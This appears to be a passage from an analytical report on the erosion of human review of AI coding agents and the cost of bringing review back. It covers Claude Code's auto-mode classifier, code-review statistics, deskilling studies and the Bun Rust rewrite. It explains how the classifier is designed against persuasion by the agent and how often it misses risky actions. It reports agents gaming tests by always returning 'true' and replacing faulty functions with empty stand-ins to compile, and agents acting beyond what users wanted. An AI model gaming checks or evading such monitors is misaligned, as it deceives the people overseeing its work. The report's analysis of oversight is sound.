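Protocols let a company pause an agent for human review, but the company's own tools and routines determine whether anyone uses the pause. The best evidence comes from software development, where programmers adopted agents early and their tools record who changed what and who looked at it. In Anthropic's sample of business traffic, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls.

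Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. A person can review an agent's work both before the agent runs a command and before someone merges its pull request.

### From approving to watching

As Claude Code's users gain experience, they turn on full automatic approval about twice as often and also interrupt the agent more. This changes both how much they oversee the agent and when. Users who interrupt the agent, rather than approve each command before it runs, may step in after some commands have already taken effect. Interrupting is good enough when mistakes can still be undone, as most can in software, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and test changes before release.

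The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many mistakes users catch, though. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. But only 11% of its stops were requests for approval before acting.

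Oversight also appears to have fallen. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could be a sensible response to a more reliable agent that needs less correcting. In the business traffic, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step takes longest.

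The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and some may have been inclined to trust it from the start.

### How the approval prompt lost its place

Many users had already limited or turned off permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

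One alternative was a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent from damaging anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox suits agents with or without human review, since it limits the damage a mistake can do.

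Auto mode, the automated review that replaced the prompts, takes less work to set up. Commands that only read files go through unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, which people can inspect later. A classifier checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. A quick first stage is set to block too much rather than too little, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a screen and can't ask, it ends the job.

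Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. By August it had made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, relying mainly on the study in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Putting the same testers behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A firm that has adopted auto mode and wants human review back would gain very little by restoring the old prompts. It would do better with a form of review that people take seriously, such as plan approval, since users reject plans far more often than single permission requests.

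The classifier did worse on real cases. Anthropic reports that it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Such cases are harder than a planted command that is obviously dangerous, and 52 is a small sample. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

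Results from real use favour auto mode, but they are less conclusive than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, although outsiders ran parts of the research.

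After the August switch, auto mode remained optional on Claude Enterprise, for developers using Anthropic's programming interface, and for customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and planned to switch these customers too within about a month. In late October it was still promising Enterprise administrators an email before their default changed. Users who had set their own default kept it, and large firms can still refuse auto mode.

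The switch also makes later usage data harder to interpret. In February Anthropic acknowledged that the old default pushed new users towards approving each action, which may explain part of the difference between new and experienced users. The new default pushes new users away from this, so a further rise in automatic approval would be weak evidence that people trust agents more.

### Work planned around agents that keep going

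Once an agent no longer stops for approval, people can organise their work differently. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that did so. Anthropic published these cases to promote auto mode, so they are evidence that such changes are possible, but not that they are typical.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, usually keeps three or four agents running at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. With the old prompts, it would have stopped at the first question and waited for him to wake up. The healthcare technology company Garner Health has built a standard development process for all its engineers, which its platform manager says is "really only possible because of auto mode".

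These routines complement agents that don't wait. The more of them a firm has, the more it loses by going back to approving individual commands. Nuro would lose a night's work, far more than the few seconds it takes to click a button. But the routines still allow review at the end, and Nuro's engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. When agents run in parallel and overnight, people therefore review their work later and in bulk.

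Zhou had earlier built a prototype that kept a person involved but took much less of that person's time. It sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through the messaging service Slack. He shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. Nothing suggests it worked badly, but an engineer's side project has trouble competing with a finished product that the vendor maintains.

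People at all three companies still keep human review for some tasks. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for Zhou, he checks the review before it goes out. A cloud engineer at Gusto verifies every call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, and Garner's platform manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In these cases a mistake would be hard to undo or would reach someone else, and people designing a system with human review would require it in roughly the same places.

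### A company that doubled its output

If agents deliver their work in bulk, somebody has to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

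Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had increased pull requests per developer by about 46% by the end of the period. They consider the direction of the effect well supported but its size uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

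The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half continued to get a human approval without a comment. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

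| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With automated review | 19 | 260 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before and commented on more of it, but nine times as many changes were merged without anyone looking at them.

The company didn't speed up careful review. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first edit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. Overall times recovered because more changes skipped careful review, some through automatic approval.

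He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were not unusually busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. These measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain, so quality may have suffered in ways that take longer to appear. The company may also have previously been reviewing more than it needed to.

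The target counted a merged pull request the same with or without a careful review, so it favoured changes that nobody read. If the company now wanted written comments on 39% of its changes again, its reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they do today. Otherwise it would have to merge fewer changes and fall short of a figure it has already announced and reached. Targets based on unreviewed output can therefore make a return to review look like a decline in productivity.

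This was one enthusiastic company with an unlimited budget, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a wider and less dramatic picture, covering open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got a formal review from another person, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

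When people do review AI-written code, they don't necessarily give it less attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### Teams that do not read the code

Some teams have deliberately stopped reading code. StrongDM, a security software company, set up an AI team in July 2025 with the rule that "code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains what the team did instead.

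Ordinary tests were not enough because the agents cheated: an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which described what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code the agents worked on. An AI model judged what fraction of runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. The team also had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real ones.

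People still decide what the software should do, but nobody examines a change before it takes effect. Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and was impressed by the imitation services, as he reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). He doubted the economics, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use, or around $20,000 a month. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but he gives no defect rates to show how good the software is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

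A team at OpenAI works in a similar but less strict way. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, people may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. A commentary on martinfowler.com, also titled *Harness Engineering*, reports that the product had over a million lines of code after five months. It argues that a good harness (the guides, tests and tools around an agent) should direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it.

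A team that wanted to start reading its code again would face a backlog. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need nearly two working years to read a million lines. Reviewers wouldn't have to read everything, but they would have to understand the parts that each change affects and still have the skill to judge them.

Automated reviewers are improving quickly, but they still miss many bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on old pull requests with bugs that people had later confirmed. The best one's top five comments identified 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that the original process had missed and people had discovered only after merging. Performance dropped sharply on one large company's private code, where understanding a bug more often required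 knowledge of the wider project. The researchers conclude that code review still needs people.

### What a firm can undo by itself

Most of what these companies have built would make a return to review expensive only for the company that built it. Garner Health would have to redesign its development process, and the company that doubled its output would have to revise its target and hire or free up reviewers. These switching costs can delay a return for years, but if review became valuable enough, either company could pay them and bring it back, whatever other firms did. Such costs can keep an industry without review only as long as each firm separately finds the change too expensive, which isn't lock-in in the economists' sense.

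*Shared tools* are different, because one firm's use can improve them for everyone. Anthropic and the safety company Apollo Research ran attacks on the auto mode classifier, and Anthropic used the attacks it missed to strengthen it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and every customer got the better version. Larger sales also give a vendor more reason to pay for such work. If the improvements mostly help agents that don't wait, each new adopter makes human review a little less attractive to the next firm.

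So far, much of the improvement seems to help both agents that wait for human review and agents that don't. A classifier can block bad actions before a person reviews the rest, and the models that write code can also explain it. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their own review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Between 39% and 46% had used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, compared with 13% to 23% who had let it comment by itself. Human review could get cheaper even if models keep getting better at checking code.

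Tools would come to favour agents that do not wait if vendors stopped developing the features that only human review needs, such as screens that summarise an agent's work and route risky items to the right person. Zhou's prototype was a tool of this kind, and its abandonment is a small warning, but one side project doesn't establish a trend. Claude Code still has plan approval and manual modes.

*Rivals' pace* could also keep companies from reviewing agents' work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies sell payroll software. Reviewing every change saves a company 3 in errors, but a company that skips review releases features faster and takes 5 in sales from a rival that reviews. If both review, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains nothing. If only one reviews, it loses 2 overall and its rival gains 5. Once both have stopped reviewing, neither will resume alone, although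 both would be better off if they resumed together.

However, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to bring back review would need permanent enforcement. The pressure would become lock-in if customers adapted to the faster pace, for instance by requiring every supplier to fix faults within four hours because most now can. A supplier with human review would then lose contracts. But if all suppliers returned to review, customers would have to accept a longer deadline, and no supplier would gain by beating it.

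There is some evidence of pressure to use AI, but little evidence that the pressure comes from customers. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because keen programmers are more likely to choose auto mode. Neither Anthropic's figure nor the pull request figure from the company with the target measures sales. If buyers don't care whether a feature arrives this week or next, a firm can slow down for review without losing them.

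### Beyond software

Evidence from other industries is very thin. In Anthropic's February study, no field outside software accounted for more than a few percent of tool calls. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this, because the data come from one vendor and the sample counts tool calls, which gives extra weight to work like coding that involves many of them.

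There are scattered signs of wider use. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, including those outside engineering, and Vorwerck reports that the company encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs. Anthropic plans to extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps, so many office workers will start with automated review without first having to approve each action for a time. Neither fact shows how often people check an agent's work before it takes effect, and no study comparable to He and colleagues' seems to have followed an insurer's claims department.

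Software may also be a poor guide to other industries. Anthropic points out that programmers can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it. An insurer might therefore take longer to trust an agent to handle large claims without human review. But reviewing a claim would cost more than checking a test result, so the insurer would save more by dropping the review. A mistaken payment would also be harder to reverse than a faulty change to code.

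## Would there still be people able to do the reviewing?

An insurer that brings back human review needs claims handlers who can tell a fair repair bill from an inflated one. Their skill complements human review, much as trained typists complemented the QWERTY keyboard. But while more people trained as typists as QWERTY spread, claims handlers become scarcer as insurers stop using them.

The shortage can make itself worse. When agents settle most claims without review, handlers get less practice and insurers train fewer newcomers. The remaining handlers miss more errors and work more slowly, which raises the cost of review. Insurers then have less reason to restore review than they had a few years earlier.

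In the worked model, the reviewed design's own value to a firm was 12. Suppose unpractised handlers reduce this to 10.5. If all firms return to review together, each gets 16.5, or 15.5 after the switching cost, compared with 16 if they don't return. So even a coordinated return would leave each firm worse off at first. If the handlers recover their skill within one period, each firm gets 18 from then on, and the return is worthwhile for firms that can wait. A lot depends on whether reviewers lose their skill, how long they take to regain it and who bears the loss in the meantime.

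### Are reviewers getting less practice?

Each reviewer can do just as much reviewing even when the share of work that gets reviewed falls. At the software company that tripled its output of pull requests, a smaller share got a written human comment, but the average reviewer commented on slightly more changes than before.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, gives more reason for concern. Developers reported that when they work with AI, they review fewer pull requests, get less feedback on their code and talk through fewer problems with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code is supposed to do. Finding and fixing bugs, which is good practice for a reviewer, was practically unchanged. Developers' impressions are weaker evidence than the company's records, but they cover informal learning that such records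 miss.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was then on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

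The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The margin of error for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

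One figure in the study supports his caution. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but trials usually find that AI raises detection, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors lost focus more than knowledge, and they could regain focus fairly quickly.

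*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether using AI weakens endoscopists' own skills. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

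| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The trial could have missed a modest loss, especially among the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden some harm caused by AI.

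Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

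This is fairly good news for an industry that wants review back, but the doctors in these colonoscopy studies never stopped examining patients, and the AI only marked spots on the screen. A claims handler whose employer lets agents settle everything would stop handling claims altogether, and the studies don't show how well she would judge a claim after ten years without handling any.

### Learning to find mistakes

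Experienced reviewers eventually retire, so newcomers have to learn the work, probably with AI available. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic on how AI access affects programmers' learning. The researchers gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

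The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users weren't significantly faster at the tasks either. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. The debugging gap is worrying for review, since finding errors is most of a reviewer's job.

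Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Two others also had the assistant write their code but then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may simply have been keener to learn.

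Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, in a session of about an hour. People learned less with it in that hour, but they might have caught up over months of work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because users spend less time working out what to ask.

Other studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that unaided ability was repeatedly flat or lower after AI help in controlled experiments, though results varied widely with the experiment's design. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

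*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked AI-assisted generally improved more slowly, except those who had reached the rosters of two elite contests. The paper's explanation is that qualifying takes real skill, so the AI users who qualify are those who use it to add to their practice rather than replace it. If that is right, an insurer could still identify good trainees with an exam taken without AI, although there might be fewer of them.

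### Decline or permanent loss?

In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues make the much stronger claim that "AI lock-in" is already emerging among individuals, in society and at the national level. They use the term for excessive reliance on AI that leaves people less skilled, less able to function independently and vulnerable if the AI becomes unavailable. They argue that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make this reliance far more dangerous.

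This is lock-in to AI in general, so it would include an industry that relied on AI but still had people reviewing the agents' work. The argument matters here because deskilled people make poor reviewers. It rests on detailed scenarios, which range from one person's fading skills to failures of national infrastructure. Such scenarios can show how a loss of skill might spread, but not that it is permanent. Kim and colleagues treat permanent dependence as still in the future, since they call for action before dependence becomes "entrenched and irreversible".

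To show that the loss of skill is permanent, researchers would have to take the AI away from people who had relied on it, or retrain them, and find that they didn't recover. The Norwegian trial comes closest to such a test, and it found no lasting loss. So the evidence so far supports some decline in skill and some loss of learning, but doesn't show that either is permanent.

*AI's Double-Edged Sword*, from the consultancy Gartner, predicts that by 2030 half of enterprises will face "irreversible skill shortages" in at least two critical roles. But one of the causes it names is wage suppression, which employers can reverse by paying more.

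### Reviewing without doing the work

A person may be able to review work that she could no longer do herself, just as an editor can spot a weak novel without being able to write a good one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* is sceptical and asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and writes none, will lose the feel for what a contract has left out, but it offers no data on lawyers. The coding experiment partly supports both views, because the gap between the groups was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about finding errors.

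Some of the knowledge also survives outside the reviewing job. As long as mechanics repair cars, they will know what a gearbox should cost, and an insurer could hire one to review repair claims. Reviewers would be harder to find if agents had taken over the underlying work too, as they might with contracts or code.

AI could make up for part of a reviewer's lost skill. In Norway, less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI than without it. AI could also help train people. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a purpose-built learning system whose users made moderately larger immediate gains than people with an ordinary AI assistant. Both groups were learning with AI, however, so this comparison doesn't show that AI can replace practice. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites evidence that explanations which take a lot of effort to follow can make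 people more inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests.

The World Economic Forum essay proposes regular practice without AI, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot from time to time. This may be hard to enforce. In the first pilot study for the coding experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were unsupervised crowd workers, and an employer could watch its staff more closely, but people clearly find using AI tempting.

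### One firm can hire, but an industry has to train

An insurer that has lost its claims handlers can hire some from a competitor. This may be slow and expensive. Gartner reports that senior posts in software development, recruiting and law often take 12 to 18 months to fill. Still, the insurer can solve the problem alone if it is willing to pay. If every insurer has let its handlers go, outbidding each other for the few who are left won't increase the number of handlers.

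Suppose an industry has 1,000 reviewers, evenly spread over careers of 25 years, so that 40 retire each year. Training takes three years, and each trainee needs an experienced reviewer as a mentor. If the industry trains nobody for ten years, it has 600 reviewers left. If it can then spare one in five of them as mentors, the newcomers only replace retirees, and the number stays at 600. If it can spare half, the number is back above 1,000 in about six years.

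In this invented example, only 200 reviewers are left after twenty years without training, and rebuilding takes about twenty years even if half of them act as mentors. A real industry could rebuild faster with better courses or people from related jobs, but the example shows how waiting makes recovery much longer without making it impossible.

Competition between insurers also discourages training. An insurer that spends three years training a handler may lose her to a rival that spent nothing on training and can offer her a higher salary. Each insurer would rather hire trained handlers than train its own, but if they all wait for the others to do the training, there will be nobody to hire. The loss of reviewers is a source of lock-in because each insurer that stops training leaves fewer handlers for the others to hire, which makes the low-oversight design relatively more attractive to them.

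Trainees can cover part of the cost of their training by accepting low pay while they learn, as apprentices have long done, but they will do so only if they expect a job at the end. A student who thinks that in five years agents will settle all claims without review has little reason to become a claims handler, even if insurers would want to hire her then.

A fall in young people's employment in jobs that AI can do would be an early warning, but employers also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people in earlier years. AI would be a more convincing explanation if the fall was larger in those jobs than in other jobs at the same firms, didn't affect older colleagues, and began only once AI could do the work. Even then, employment figures don't measure what people learn at work, so they would include a junior claims handler who spends her days forwarding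 AI agents' decisions and isn't learning to review claims.

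## Could AI itself make it cheap to switch back?

An AI agent that can settle an insurance claim may also be able to rewrite the claims software so that large payments wait for a person's approval. The railways that kept their small coal wagons had no such help. If agents can do most of the work of switching, past cases of lock-in may be a poor guide to how long an industry would go without human review.

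### Why old switching costs may disappear

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper, predicts that the cost of switching away from systems such as payroll software and bank accounts will approach zero as AI agents get cheaper. Firms seldom leave these systems because someone has to move years of data, redirect recurring payments, rebuild the settings and notify everyone the firm deals with. This work is tedious, but it is easy to check whether the data arrived. Agents could match the old database to the new one, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one was stable.

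Agents might even let firms avoid choosing between networks. According to the paper, they can keep a user active on several networks at once and pass messages between them, so nobody has to organise a joint move. An insurer could have an agent write and maintain a separate gateway for each of its 300 garages, which would be impractical for human programmers.

The paper allows two exceptions. One is context that a firm can't export, such as a long history of interactions that trains a better model. The other is partners who refuse to move, which is the insurer's main problem. In the worked model, if switching were free, the advantage at which a firm would return to review on its own would fall only from 7 to 6, because the firm would still lose 6 in its dealings with partners. A gateway could reduce that loss only if the garages were willing to wait.

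### Cheap work and scarce checking

The paper also argues that people's capacity to check work stays scarce while agents' capacity to do the work grows. It models the cost of checking a task as the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the reviewer's experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Experienced reviewers are faster but more expensive. For example, if wages are proportional to experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much and takes half the time, so each check costs about 41% more.

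This formula suits long-term decisions better than repair bills. The paper counts the whole wait because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known, but a claims handler who compares a bill with a price list is done in a few minutes.

Cheap agents make it easier for a firm that wants human review back to rebuild the software for it, but they also produce more work for people to check. According to the paper, firms will probably ration checking or inspect samples, and pay for experts mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm itself.

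Cheaper agents don't necessarily make review less attractive, though. Suppose an agent settles a claim for $2 and human review adds $20. If the agent's cost falls to 20 cents, review rises from 91% to 99% of the total, but it still adds $20. Review becomes harder to afford only if reviewers' wages rise or there is more to review. Software companies do have more to review, as the company that tripled its pull requests found. Car insurers may not, because the number of claims depends mostly on the number of accidents, although customers' own agents could make it easier to file and dispute claims.

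The paper also describes a network effect that favours checking. Each dispute a platform resolves becomes a precedent, which makes later similar cases faster and cheaper to judge. An insurer with a large file of reviewed claims would therefore pay less for review than a newcomer. But an industry that had stopped reviewing would add no new precedents, and its old ones would gradually go out of date.

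### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best-documented large conversion by AI is of Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept occurring in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this between May 3 and May 14 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

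Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. One instance translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. The first full version produced about 16,000 errors when the agents tried to compile it (turn it into a program that runs). They fixed these errors and then worked on Bun's tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

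The finished change added 1,009,272 lines and used about $165,000 worth of AI at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares the $165,000 to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier company. On that basis, AI cut the direct cost by about two-thirds and the time by far more.

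Sumner supervised the agents throughout. When he asked for code that compiled, some of them replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself, but he doesn't claim to have read it all. The conversion was this fast partly because people didn't read most of the code. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading a million lines in eleven days would have taken 38 people working eight hours a day.

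Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, calls the result a million lines of unreviewed code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he is hardly neutral, but he reasonably asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything. Tests are well suited to checking that a translation behaves like the original, which was the aim here, but they still missed some faults. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (faults that the rewrite introduced), all since fixed. In one, a check that ran in every version of the Zig program was translated into an almost identical line of Rust that was left out of the released version, along with some necessary work inside the check.

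Getting from finished code to a stable release took much longer than the rewrite. Claude Code was running on the new version by June 17, but *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the general release only on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. The release also included many new features and fixes, so the delay doesn't measure how long it took to check the translation.

Meanwhile, proposed changes were piling up. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later put the project's total at over 5,000, and found that the bot had made about 15,800 commits (saved changes) in a month, compared with Sumner's 790. Both are critical bloggers, and some of the open requests may be duplicates that nobody intends to merge. Still, we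 would expect numbers like these if agents were writing code faster than the team could decide what to do with it.

### What the insurer would not get from a rewrite

Adding a pause and a review screen to claims software is a much smaller job than translating Bun's half a million lines of code, so code alone seems unlikely to keep an industry locked in.

But Gergely thinks a conversion like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. An insurer that had let agents maintain its software for years might have the money but nobody who understood the system. Its tests would also be less helpful, because they could confirm that a payment waits for approval but not that a claims handler can tell from the screen whether a repair bill is inflated. To test that, the insurer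 would have to give handlers some inflated bills and see how many they caught.

Bun's users also didn't have to coordinate the switch. The new version was meant to behave like the old one, and each user could install it with a single command. Bringing back human review, by contrast, affects partners, because some answers that used to take seconds then take an hour.

The table sorts the costs of returning to review by how much AI could help.

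| Cost of returning | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Add pauses, review screens and tests | Deciding which actions should wait |
| Interfaces | Build a gateway for each partner | Partners' willingness to wait |
| Documentation | Explain old code and summarise logs | Checking the summaries, and gaps where nobody kept a record |
| Agreement among firms | Contact every firm and draft terms | Doubt about whether the others will really move |
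| Contracts | Find every clause with a reply deadline | The other side's consent |
| Reviewers' time | Sort cases and gather the evidence | Reading and judging each case |
| Slower service | Prepare the file before the handler opens it | The wait for her decision |

AI could help a good deal with the first three. Contracts are harder. An agent could find the deadlines in 300 garage contracts within hours, but the garages wouldn't have to agree to change them. If the contracts last three years and expire at an even rate, the insurer would wait 18 months for half of them to come up for renewal.

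Whether AI would help firms reach agreement is the most uncertain. Agents could make negotiation much easier, for instance by asking hundreds of firms in an afternoon what terms they would accept. But an insurer that doubts its competitors' promises will probably doubt them just as much when the competitors' agents make them.

### Reviewer hours at one insurer

A rough calculation shows how the cost of reviewers compares with the cost of software. Apart from the software costs, which come from the Bun port, the figures are invented:

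- The insurer handles a million claims a year and wants a person to review the 10% with large payments.
- A handler needs 15 minutes for each of these. One in ten raises a question that takes another hour.
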